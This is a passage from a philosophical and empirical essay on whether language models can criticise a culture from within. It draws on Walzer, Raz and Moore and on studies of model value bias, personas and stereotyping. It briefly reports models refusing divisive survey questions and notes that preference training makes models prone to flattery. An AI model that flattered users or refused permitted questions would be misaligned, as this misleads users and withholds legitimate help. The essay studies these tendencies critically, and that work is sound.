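Regional models help in some respects. AfriqueQwen, an open model trained for African languages with 14 billion parameters, scored 99.5 percent on the Igbo test in English and 74.4 percent in Igbo. Its score fell far less than that of Llama, which is five times as large. But the score of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash fell only 1.1 points when the questions were in Igbo, so a regional corpus is not the only way to keep the drop small. Even models trained only on Arabic favored Western items in the study by Naous and colleagues. Developers of regional models may also apply the usual filters.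 *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes an Indian model whose developers kept only documents that classifiers had rated as high quality.

How developers measure improvement also affects which texts they train on. In a Norwegian study that Hershcovich and colleagues describe, adding fiction to the training data lowered a model's overall benchmark scores but made its writing more varied and readable. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have left the fiction out, and the model would have missed whatever it could have learned from it about how Norwegians judge one another.

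Prompting a model in the local language sometimes makes the distortion worse. Prompts in Chinese, for example, brought more of the state's wording into the answers. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked models for stories in three Indian traditions, including the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji and classical Tamil poetry. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced text up to 27 percentage points less similar to the authentic works than English prompts did. The comparison relied on automatic measures of similarity, which may work less well across languages.

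In retrieval, a program finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This can add local sources without new training, but it has the same weakness as the collection it searches. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li, Haider and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media moved a model's answers toward that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Retrieval lets a reader see which documents the model received, so someone from the country can object that a passage came from a ministry or a foreign newspaper. But Hershcovich and colleagues warn that retrieval can also make a weak claim look documented.

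## Whether a model trained on the world's text is a detached critic

A model that has learned what a people mean by their value words still has to judge by somebody's standards. A detached critic judges a society by standards that come from outside it. A model trained on text from nearly everywhere might be detached because it belongs to no society, or because it treats one society's standards as universal. Or it might adopt the standards of whichever society a question concerns, in which case it would not be detached.

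### Travelers, hotels and judges

Walzer pictures critics who belong nowhere as travelers from different countries who meet in a neutral place, such as outer space, and have to cooperate. To stop them from insisting on their own customs, he imagines taking away their knowledge of their values. Because language carries values, he also makes them forget their native languages and gives them a pidgin drawn from all those languages, "a more perfect Esperanto". He grants that they might agree on one set of principles, and that these should govern their life together in space. But he sees no reason why they should take the principles home, where people already share a morality and a language.

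Walzer admits that the story is a caricature of philosophers who follow Rawls. He extends it by imagining people who have forgotten their homes and must design rooms that any of them could live in. They would come up with something like a Hilton. All the rooms would be the same, unless luxury suites brought in money to improve the worst ones (a joke about Rawls's difference principle). The designers might still long for the homes they could no longer remember. Walzer allows that hotels matter to some people. Kafka wrote that he felt more at home in hotel rooms than at home, and exiles and refugees need the shelter of a minimal morality that strangers can agree on, though most of them want a new home in the end.

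A model that answered every moral question with principles nobody could object to could help strangers who have to get along, but it would not have explained to the merchants of Israel why it was wrong to keep a debtor's pledged cloak overnight.

Nagel hopes to discover principles from "no particular point of view", whereas the travelers invent theirs. Walzer accepts that people can step back from their own position but doubts they can step back all the way to nowhere. He also thinks the view from nowhere yields too little. "Don't be indifferent to suffering" is a much weaker principle than "Love thy neighbor as thyself", and someone standing nowhere would struggle to work out what it means for any actual practice.

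The imperial judge, by contrast, has a particular standpoint. Walzer goes on to imagine him as a native of the colony he judges, such as an Anglophile Indian who studied at Oxford, broke with local ways and came home out of duty. This judge presumably knows the language and customs, but he is detached because he applies a standard that he learned at Oxford and takes to be universal.

Walzer's historical example is the Spanish in Central America, who condemned human sacrifice as contrary to natural law. Natural law is supposed to bind everyone, but they understood it as Catholics. Walzer thinks they may have been right about human sacrifice, though their criticism mainly served to justify conquest.

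These pictures lead to different predictions about a language model. If it has no particular standpoint, its default answers should not resemble any one society's and should hardly change with the person asking. If it is like the imperial judge, its default answers should resemble one group's, even when a prompt asks for a view that belongs to nobody. If it shifts among many standpoints, its answers should change with the cues in a prompt and come close to the views of the people those cues point to.

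### A mixture of sources

Walzer's travelers lose their native languages, but pretraining gives a model no reason to merge the languages and outlooks in its corpus. A simple way to describe what it learns instead is a *mixture model*:

p(x) = Σ π_k p_k(x)

Here x is a passage of text, p_k(x) is the probability that source k would produce it, and the weight π_k is that source's share of the corpus. The weights sum to one. To produce text from a mixture, a program would choose a source at random according to the weights and then draw a passage from that source's distribution, p_k.

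A cue c in the prompt changes the weights, because some sources are more likely than others to have written it. The new weight of source k is

π_k(c) = π_k p_k(c) / Σ_j π_j p_j(c)

Suppose a source has a weight of 0.05, and a cue is 50 times more likely in its texts than in the rest of the corpus. After the cue, its weight is (0.05 × 50) / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1) = 2.5 / 3.45, or about 0.72. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to 0.99. A source that began with a weight of 0.0005 would reach only about 0.02 after the first cue, so a small community needs much more distinctive cues to gain a large weight.

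Suppose the writers of one society hold that grown children must house their aging parents, and those of a larger society hold that they need not. A model that mixed these views would produce one on some occasions and the other on the rest, while a model that averaged them would produce half a duty, which neither society believes in. If the prompt didn't point to either society, the mixed model would produce the larger society's view more often, and at a low temperature almost every time. It could therefore behave like the imperial judge when no society is mentioned and like a member of a particular society when that society is mentioned.

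Real models don't fit this idealization. No society is a single source. Israel's writings, for example, include the words of both Amos and Amaziah. A model also doesn't keep its sources separate, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Where one society has little text, the model fills the gaps from others, as OLMo did when it described a Korean neighbor as wearing a kimono.

Post-training causes the largest departure, because developers reward some answers regardless of which source they come from. Suppose the source in the example always gives one answer, the rest of the corpus gives another, and post-training rewards the other answer by two extra points. With β at 1 in the earlier formula, the source's weight, which the cue had raised to 0.72, falls back to about 0.26. Post-training can also teach answers that hardly any source gives, such as a refusal or a balanced list of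 opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which post-training, more than the pretraining data alone, decisively shaped the worldview a model expressed. The make-up of a corpus is therefore a poor guide to the views a finished model will express, so researchers have to query the model itself to find out.

### Default answers on value surveys

Researchers often place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarizes large international surveys of values. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind it: happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, attitudes to homosexuality and to abortion, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy. A statistical procedure reduces these to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational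 values; the other, from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; final version 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the ten questions to five OpenAI models. The prompts told each model that it was "an average human being" or something similar, such as a "world citizen". GPT-4o's answers put it 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo came closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. The prompts specified something close to Nagel's view from no particular place, but the models gave the views of a few rich countries, as one would expect of an imperial judge.

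A newer replication supports part of this result. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, including four from Chinese developers. They varied widely on the other axis, from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for a small Qwen model. Most of the 12 are small or old by late-2026 standards. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also in the self-expressive half but much closer than GPT-4o to the average of the 88 countries on this map.

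GPT-4o landed next to Finland, so the shared region is not simply the United States. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that Americans are strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than people in other industrial democracies. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier evidence that models' opinions lean toward those of educated, wealthy and left-leaning people. Similarly, Walzer's judge learned his standards at Oxford, and they may have been as foreign to an English village as to an Indian one.

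Some evidence fits the idea that models have no particular cultural standpoint. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' representations of different countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six cultural dimensions, while the real countries did not. Such a model would flatten the differences that a connected critic depends on. But a middling score can also come from adding up answers that lean in opposite directions, so it doesn't prove that the model held a middling view on any one question.

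Refusals are another sign of detachment. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused in all 30 wordings to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. These models answered most of the other questions, so they were not detached on everything. But they refused some of the questions that divide societies most, where a social critic would have the most to say.

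People ask chatbots about dilemmas more often than they give them survey questions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas. In one, the eldest child of struggling parents receives a job offer abroad. In another, a family presses the user to marry someone respectable, but the user feels nothing for that person. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average was 4.23 when the question was in English and named no country. One of the scoring models also rated how strongly the advice stressed personal autonomy, and the average across all conditions was about 4.6 out of 5. The models' default advice in these tests clearly reflected an individualist standpoint.

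Jeripity Venkata also reports that the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values of the users' own countries. That figure is doubtful. On one survey question, the comparison puts China's average at the bottom of the scale and Mexico's at the top, which would require everyone in each country to have chosen the most extreme answer. The calculation probably stretched the differences between countries to fill the scale. The order of the countries on each question is more trustworthy than the size of any gap.

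### Whether a model takes after its developer's country

If models judge by the standards of a home culture, as imperial judges do, Chinese and American models might judge by different standards. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), using statements debated on the website Kialo. They kept 281 statements that related to at least one of the six cultural dimensions proposed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. They asked two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, to weigh the arguments and agree or disagree with each statement.

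The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The American models also supported a right to decide when and how to die, which the Chinese models rejected. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the country where they were built. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese usually made no statistically significant difference, which counts against the idea that the models change standpoint with the language.

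The contrast between the two countries is weaker than it looks, because the groups were compared only on statements they disagreed about. Across all the statements, the four models leaned the same way on several dimensions. In both languages, their responses favored equality over hierarchy and individual choice over the group, and DeepSeek's were less accepting of unequal power than GPT-4.1's. This common lean is also uncertain, because a neutral score depends on which statements Kialo's users happened to post. The same four models also helped label what each statement measured, and four people checked a sample.

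Other studies differ on how much the developer's country matters. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and in ErnieBot, a Chinese model. *Faithful or evasive?* cites an evaluation in which models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by country. Developers in both countries may well use similar text and post-training methods, which would explain why their models differ in detail but share a general outlook.

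### Unstable scores

All these results depend on the assumption that a model has a position to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged that assumption with five leading models of 2024. They asked the models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114. Such a shift suggests that the model had no settled answer. It is not a change of standpoint, because the order of the options is unrelated to any society's views.

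Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model showed preferences when it had to choose between lives in two countries, but it chose "no preference" every time when they added a neutral option. The belief that all lives count equally is a substantive moral position, even if the model's answer looks like a view from nowhere. Most traditions have had to reach that belief through argument. Like Nagel's principle about suffering, though, it offers little guidance on how to live.

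Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability question by question with a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The researchers measured how much one model's answers varied when they repeated a question and when they reworded the instructions, then divided the sum of the two by the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually only slightly. A friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries on the map.

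These findings make claims such as "GPT-4o has Finnish values" untenable, but they weaken the claim about a general region less. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so a high value means only that researchers can't reliably tell one model from another. In the earlier study, GPT-4o was more than four units from Jordan, which is farther than a change of tone moved any model. On average, both changes of tone also moved models further toward self-expressive and secular values. The evidence that models lean toward one part of the world is therefore stronger than any estimate of how far they lean, though Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English.

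### Language as a cue

If models reflect different cultures in turn, a question in Danish should elicit Danish values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine what a random group of people would say about an issue, with the language of the prompt as the only cue. They chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, which would make it easy to spot answers closer to American opinion. In Google's Gemma family, models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' opinions better, but OpenAI's models showed no such pattern outside English. Evidently, a model can become more fluent in a language without coming closer to its speakers' views.

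Jeripity Venkata separated the effect of language from that of a stated nationality. Asking questions in a user's own language lowered the average individualism score from 4.23 to 3.94. Asking in English with a sentence such as "I am from India" lowered it to 3.71, and using both cues lowered it to 3.74. Nationality was therefore the stronger cue. With the country held constant, switching to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4. If using a language led models to adopt its speakers' outlook, the three models should at least have shifted in the same direction.

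Language sometimes works as the mixture model predicts. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they read about the same symptoms in English rather than Chinese. An earlier study found a similar difference in people. The study of moral questions in English and Chinese described above also found that language changed models' verdicts.

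A model might answer in one language while working in another. In 2024 the computer scientist Chris Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 models simple tasks in other languages, such as translating a French word into Chinese, and converted the activations at each layer into words. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer was often more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it only near the final layer. They concluded that the models' concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, a weaker claim than saying the models translate everything into English.

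In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal processing as it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing was common to all three languages, although English seemed to have a privileged role. Concepts that many languages share would suit Walzer's travelers. But "small" has an exact equivalent in most languages, and words such as "honor" may not. If a model processed a Chinese value word through its nearest English equivalent, it would be judging by a foreign standard, and the output would not reveal this. The experiments suggest that this is possible but do not show that it happens.

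### Personas and stereotypes

A user can also tell a model whose view to give. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a person born and living in a particular country, the average distance between its answers and that country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. This is some of the best evidence that a model can give the views of many countries, since its default answers had been farther from Jordan than from any other country.

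For Finland the instruction had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's distance from the Finns rose from 0.20 when it answered as "an average human being" to 2.43 when it was told to answer as a Finn. Its distance from the Swiss and the Taiwanese also grew. The prompts increased the distance or did not reduce it for about three countries in ten.

Montesquieu wrote *Persian Letters* partly in the voice of Usbek, a Persian traveler puzzled by France. As Walzer points out, Montesquieu is the real critic, and Usbek's innocence is a mask for French sophistication. A model's Finnish persona may also be a mask, shaped by other people's ideas about Finland.

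The advice study contains a similar case. Of its ten countries, Japan is the most accepting of divorce and the least religious in the surveys. Yet when users writing in English said they were from Japan, the advice scored 3.50, the same as for users from China and Mexico. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated image of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. But the models that scored the advice also knew each user's country, so the same image could have influenced the scores.

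Khan and colleagues had less success with personas than Tao and colleagues did. They told models to answer as people from 15 countries and compared the results with real people's answers. Even after a program had optimized the prompts, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. On average, then, people from another country would have been a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing someone from that country. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the cultural map reduces ten questions to two scores. A model can get both scores nearly right for Jordan and still be wrong about what Jordanians think on many particular questions.

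Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status of each of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The models then answered 55 of the survey's questions. These profiles slightly raised the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own, from 0.584 to 0.613. But in 80.8 percent of cases, the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. If the model's answers were replaced with those of another real member of the group, the figure would be about 50 percent.

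Some of this is unavoidable. Real people vary around the typical answer, so anyone who knows only a stranger's age and schooling should guess near it. But careful guessing would not exaggerate the differences between groups, as five of the seven models did. A small Qwen model's shift toward the typical answers is also harder to justify, because the profiles made the model less accurate.

Zhong and colleagues then replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments, which GPT-5 had helped to write from the same profiles. GPT-5.1 stereotyped less, with its figure falling from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. But the correlation between its answers and people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is lower than when it had no information about the person. Without that information, the default answers of the seven models correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.93, which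 again suggests a common standpoint.

A model that gives the opinion of a culture's typical member would be a poor social critic even if it reported that opinion accurately. Amos was not a typical Israelite, and a model prompted to answer as an average Israelite of his time would more likely produce views like Amaziah's.

The mixture model may explain why naming a nationality so often produces a stereotype. Suppose a country's own writers supply 1 percent of a corpus and foreigners writing about the country supply 4 percent, and that both groups are 50 times as likely as everyone else to name it. Once a prompt names the country, the local writers get about 14 percent of the weight, the foreigners 58 percent and everyone else 28 percent, so the language model would mostly repeat what outsiders say.

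If the prompt also quoted a proverb or law that local writers are 50 times as likely to use as either of the other groups, their weight would rise to about 89 percent. If real models behave this way, a user who wants criticism from within a tradition would do better to quote its own texts and disputes than to ask the model to pretend to be a member. Tao and colleagues relied on country names, so their results may understate what a model can do with better cues.

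## Whether criticism from within needs membership or only knowledge

If better cues worked perfectly, a model could tell how a tradition's members would judge any new case and give reasons they would accept, but it would still not be a member. Walzer writes that the connected critic does more than wish people well and "seeks the success of their common enterprise", sometimes at considerable personal risk. A model has no share in that enterprise and loses nothing if the enterprise fails.

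Having a stake in a society might help a critic understand it better, give the critic a right to be heard, or provide the motive to criticize at all. The supposition here is that the model already has the understanding, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can fully grasp a community's values without sharing them. Legal philosophers have thought hardest about the related question of how people can state rules they do not accept.

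### Stating a rule without accepting it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two points of view on a rule. As Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* (2023), people take the internal point of view if they accept the rule as a reason for their own conduct and criticize those who break it. An observer who does not accept the rule takes the external point of view. Such an observer might record only that drivers stop at red lights. A more perceptive observer would add that drivers regard the light as a reason to stop and blame anyone who ignores it. Even the more perceptive observer is only describing the drivers, not saying that anyone should stop.

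Hart's student Joseph Raz noticed that ordinary advice fits neither description. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes his best-known example. An Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both know that the friend is stating what Orthodox Judaism requires and does not think the other man really ought to do it. In another example, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. Raz called these *detached statements*. To guide somebody who holds a point of view, the speaker adopts it without sharing it, as lawyers do when they advise clients.

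The law of the pledge, on which Amos relied, shows how the kinds of statement differ:

| Kind of statement | What someone might say |
|---|---|
| External, about behavior | "Lenders here usually return cloaks by sundown." |
| External, about attitudes | "People here think it wrong to keep a cloak overnight." |
| Detached | "You ought to return that cloak," from someone who does not accept the law |
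| Committed | "You ought to return that cloak," from someone who does |

Hart eventually, though reluctantly, accepted Raz's category of detached statements. Other philosophers find it puzzling that a statement could both describe a rule and guide conduct, and some think detached statements are really conditionals of the form "if you accept this law, then ...".

Suppose the Catholic expert converts to Judaism. If his friend repeats the question, he will give the same answer, since he already knew the law. But he now has to follow the rule himself, and his friend can reproach him if he doesn't. He also has a reason to object, unasked, when his friend breaks it. Converts show that a critic need not be born into a tradition. This example also shows that a member and an outsider can make the same criticism in the same words.

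### Engaged and disengaged grasp

An outsider can apply a culture's rules about cloaks more easily than its value words. The philosopher A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains this by distinguishing between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that cats have four legs uses the word "cats", while someone who says that "cats" has four letters mentions it. Similarly, a historian can learn enough about a society to see that its judgments about chastity were correct, given what its members meant, while only mentioning the concept. To use it, the historian would have to take on practical commitments, such as treating the fact that an act is unchaste as a reason against it.

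Moore later called these a *disengaged* and an *engaged* grasp of a concept. A person with a disengaged grasp can recognize when the concept applies and understand others who apply it. A person with an engaged grasp is also prepared to apply it in their own thinking and to live accordingly. Williams's sympathetic observer has only a disengaged grasp.

Moore compares the loss of an ethical outlook with the passage of time. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. People today can see that this was knowledge, but they can no longer truly say, "Nobody has ever walked on the moon." Likewise, someone outside Israel's tradition can see that the merchants' dealings were oppression in Israel's sense of the word, but cannot accuse the merchants of it in their own voice. As Moore notes, they could do so while playing a part, and a model does something similar when it speaks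 as Amos on request.

A model with perfect understanding would have a complete disengaged grasp of a tradition's concepts. It might also have an engaged grasp of a few. If post-training leads a model to refuse requests it classifies as cruel, the concept of cruelty guides what it does. But its developers chose the values that guide it in this way, and a user's question about chastity or the Sabbath does not lead the model to organize its conduct around either.

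It is less clear that this weakens its criticism. The difference between a member and an observer should be clearest in cases the community has not yet settled, where an observer has no agreed judgment to report. When Amos called cheating with false weights a form of oppression, he was proposing how Israel should apply the idea of oppression. But a detached speaker can make such proposals too, as lawyers do when they argue a new point for a client. McBride observes that working out what rabbinical law requires may take moral judgment. The Catholic expert in that law would then have to judge as a good rabbi would, and his own morality could influence him without his noticing. A model runs the same risk, given how far its default answers lean toward self-expression and individual choice. Belonging to the tradition would lower that risk, but so would better knowledge of how its best interpreters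 reason.

### What detached criticism can do

Karl Marx, a German exile in London and an atheist, gave a good example of detached criticism. When English writers defended a working week of seven twelve-hour days, he wrote, "and that in a country of Sabbatarians!" Marx did not believe that God had commanded a day of rest, but his readers did, so he could shame them by appealing to that belief. Walzer cites the remark as an appeal to common values, whose existence Marxists usually denied.

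Much of what a model could offer as criticism from within would be of this kind. It could tell a lender that a law he professes requires him to return the cloak, or tell a government what its own constitution promises. McBride gives an analysis of detached statements that shows how much force such criticism has. Let I stand for "you intend to live by the tradition", let φ stand for "you return the cloak", and let O mean "you ought". The lender could take the criticism in two ways:

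- Narrow scope: I → O(φ). If you intend to live by the tradition, then you ought to return the cloak.
- Wide scope: O(I → φ). You ought to make sure that, if you intend to live by the tradition, you return the cloak.

McBride rejects the narrow reading because it would let people create duties just by forming intentions. Anyone who intended to be a serial killer would then have a duty to kill. The wide reading requires only consistency, which the lender can achieve either by giving back the cloak or by ceasing to intend to live by the tradition. McBride points out that the Orthodox Jew might reconsider his faith if he found the advice wholly objectionable.

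Amos would not have accepted that second way out. He wanted the merchants to stop cheating and to remain faithful to the covenant, and a critic who wants the common enterprise to succeed has to defend the ideal as well as apply it. A model could argue for keeping the law, for instance by citing the memory of slavery in Egypt, but it would again be appealing to something the lender can give up. Detached criticism is therefore strongest against people who would never abandon the ideal, such as most Victorian Sabbatarians, and weak where an ideal is already fading and people want an excuse to drop it.

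A detached statement also leaves open whether the rule is a good one. On Raz's account, as Carpentier explains, someone who calls a law valid but immoral makes a detached statement about the law and a committed one about morality. A model can likewise report what a tradition demands of a widow and add that the demand is cruel. That added judgment probably reflects the model's post-training, so readers need to be able to distinguish it from the report.

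Raz's examples work because both friends know which point of view the speaker has adopted. A user who asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad and leave struggling parents at home doesn't know which point of view the answer reflects, and the answer may rest on unstated individualist standards. So a model's criticism is best described as a detached statement only when the user or the model has made the point of view explicit. Even then, the description fits how a reader can use the words, but it does not establish that the model adopts a point of view the way Raz's Catholic does.

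### Strangers and exiles

A stake in a society can also hinder understanding of it. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Stranger* (English translation, 1950), recalls that some Italian cities brought in judges from outside because no native was free of family and party ties. He thought that strangers are more objective because habit and loyalty do not bind them, and that people tell strangers things they would hide from anyone closer. If knowledge of a society depends partly on what its members will tell others, an outsider can sometimes learn more than a member.

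Simmel's stranger, however, "comes today and stays tomorrow", and so belongs to the group while remaining distant from it. He says the inhabitants of Sirius are not strangers to people on Earth, because they have no relation to them. People do have a relation to a chatbot they consult every day, but its mixture of nearness and distance is different from the stranger's. Simmel says that people share only general qualities with a stranger, such as a common humanity. A model might know the most particular things about a people without sharing even those qualities. Many of the Italian cities also reviewed a judge's conduct at the end of his term, so he had something to lose.

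Walzer agrees that critics are often marginal, but he denies that this makes them detached. In his view, marginal people suffer from "ambiguous connection" and might lose their reasons for criticizing if they were freed from their difficulties. He treats exile similarly. John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* as a refugee in Holland, where he became more involved than ever with the opponents of the Stuart kings. He argued mainly from Protestant theology that only sincere faith saves, so forcing people to profess a faith cannot save them. An atheist could have made the same argument to English Protestants, and it would have been just as valid, but Walzer doubts that a detached observer would have had Locke's reason for making it.

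Walzer asks what would motivate a perfectly disinterested spectator to become a critic rather than a skeptic, a mere onlooker, or a meddler like the Greek gods. Nagel answers that people who step back can keep their moral convictions, but that there then seem to be too many values, "coming from every life and drowning out those that arise from our own". This fairly describes a model trained on the writings of many societies, except that before post-training the model may have no values of its own to drown out.

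A model doesn't need a motive of its own to tell a reader how a society falls short, since the reader who asks has one. But Amos criticized Israel at the royal shrine without being asked, and the priest Amaziah told him to go home. People who profit from an injustice are unlikely to ask a chatbot to condemn it. Developers could instruct a model to raise such matters unasked, and they would then partly decide what it condemns and when.

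### The right to be heard

Psychologists have tested whether people accept criticism of their group as readily from a knowledgeable outsider as from a member. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, compared reactions to criticism of Australia from Australians and from foreigners. People responded more defensively to the foreigners, however much experience of Australia the foreigners had. According to the University of Queensland (2004), foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years were received no better than those who had never visited.

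Listeners' reactions depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive. This supports Walzer's view that people listen to critics who want the common enterprise to succeed. Knowledge also mattered, because a third experiment found that a lack of experience could hurt a critic from inside the group. Thürmer and McCrea (2021) warn in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that the classic studies of this effect were largely underpowered, with too few participants to give reliable results. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) found the effect again among African American, European American and Latinx students. The critics in all these studies were presented as human. Listeners might credit a model with good intentions, or they might suspect the company that built it.

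Members' defensiveness toward outsiders does not show that outsiders have no right to be heard. If the lender has kept the cloak overnight, the complaint is correct whoever makes it. The better argument for a member's special standing concerns sacrifice. Members who call for change will usually share in the sacrifice, while an outsider leaves all of it to other people. An outsider therefore needs more standing to make demands than to make detached statements. A model that urges a daughter to defy her family does not risk losing them, as she does. This is a good reason for her to discount its urging, but a much weaker reason to discount its account of what her religion teaches about forced marriage.

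### Who stands behind the words

Listeners can ask whether a human critic means what he says, but a model may be unable to mean what it says. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) develops this objection from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas holds that people trying to reach an understanding claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they share with their listeners, and that they are sincere. Monti argues that chatbots cannot make these claims themselves, because they have no experience of the world, no standing as their listeners' equals, and no inner states to express. In Monti's view, the validity of their words derives only from claims that people made in the training texts. Chatbots also cannot reflect on and reinterpret themselves, as people do when they argue about what they want.

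Whether models have inner states is disputed, but even if they have none, much of Monti's objection need not rule out criticism from within. Derived validity is less of a defect when the critic is holding people to claims that they or their ancestors made. A listener who doubts a model's account of the law of the pledge can check it against Exodus. Monti himself thinks that chatbots would come closer to the reciprocity of human conversation if they could show which training sources an answer drew on. A detached speaker also has less to be sincere about. Raz's Catholic never claims to accept rabbinical law, so his friend only has to trust that he reports it honestly. Amos's listeners had to trust him about more than that, and the risk he took gave them some reason to.

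Another reply is that a person or institution can answer for a machine's words. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that law or convention could treat artificial speech as *proxy speech*, for which somebody else is responsible. This would settle whom to sue over a false accusation, but it would not make the responsible party care about the society, since a company can accept liability in a country without caring about that country's future.

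Montesquieu criticized France through Usbek, a fictional Persian traveler who had no stake in the country, though Montesquieu himself had a great deal at stake there. A French columnist who asks a model to describe Paris through the eyes of a baffled foreigner, checks the result and publishes it under her own name is in Montesquieu's position. The model has supplied part of the foreigner's voice, and perhaps some knowledge that she lacked.

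When a user just asks a chatbot what is wrong with France, nobody has yet endorsed the criticism it gives. The writers in the training corpus meant what they wrote, but they did not write about this case. The developers shaped the chatbot's manner and values, but they have not read the answer and may disagree with it. The user can adopt the criticism after weighing it.

Criticism can be right even when its author is unknown, but one chatbot may answer the same question for millions of people. Monti worries that whoever controls such systems could spread a preferred moral vocabulary through public debate, and that people would come to understand their own needs through it. He regards this as a new form of domination. A model controlled by a company or government could then lack the distance from power that Walzer asks of a critic, even if the model has no ambitions of its own.

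## How members judge a model's account of their values

The people a model's criticism describes can judge it for themselves, no matter who vouches for it. Walzer argues that an interpretation of a culture succeeds only if the people who take part in that culture can recognize themselves in it. He means all of them, not just scholars and clergy, whom he regards as the strictest readers but only an intermediate audience. The poets and law students who graded models' readings in earlier experiments were also experts in this intermediate position.

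### What recognition can and cannot show

Walzer's remarks on equality suggest why recognition is necessary. Workers can be mistaken about facts, such as how unequal incomes are or how often people rise, but Walzer doubts they can be wrong about the value of equality in their own lives. If they recognize nothing of their own in an account of what equality means to them, the account probably describes someone else's value.

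Members' recognition of themselves in a model's account is not enough to show that the account is right, because flattery can also produce it. The prophet Isaiah complained that the people asked to hear "smooth things", and Walzer notes that the professional prophets of courts and temples usually obliged. Flattery can consist entirely of true statements. Someone could have praised the merchants of Israel for keeping the Sabbath, and they would have recognized themselves because they did keep it. Language models are prone to flattery because preference optimization rewards answers that people like.

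Members can also accept a vague account. In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students a personality sketch supposedly based on a test they had taken. The sketches were all identical, but the students rated their accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. A model could tell almost any people that they honor their parents but sometimes neglect them, and most would agree.

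A community can come to recognize an account of its values that it first rejected, even without following it. Walzer writes that readers are also "re-readers who change their minds", and that the population of readers changes. Amos had to leave the shrine at Beth-El, and most Israelites did not do what he urged, yet people copied down his words and kept them.

A critic could misuse this point by insisting that everyone who disagrees will eventually change their minds. The reasons people give for rejecting a criticism help guard against that. "Nobody here has ever thought that" counts heavily against an interpretation, while "That's true, but you shouldn't say it in front of foreigners" hardly counts against it.

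### Finding a shared view without an answer key

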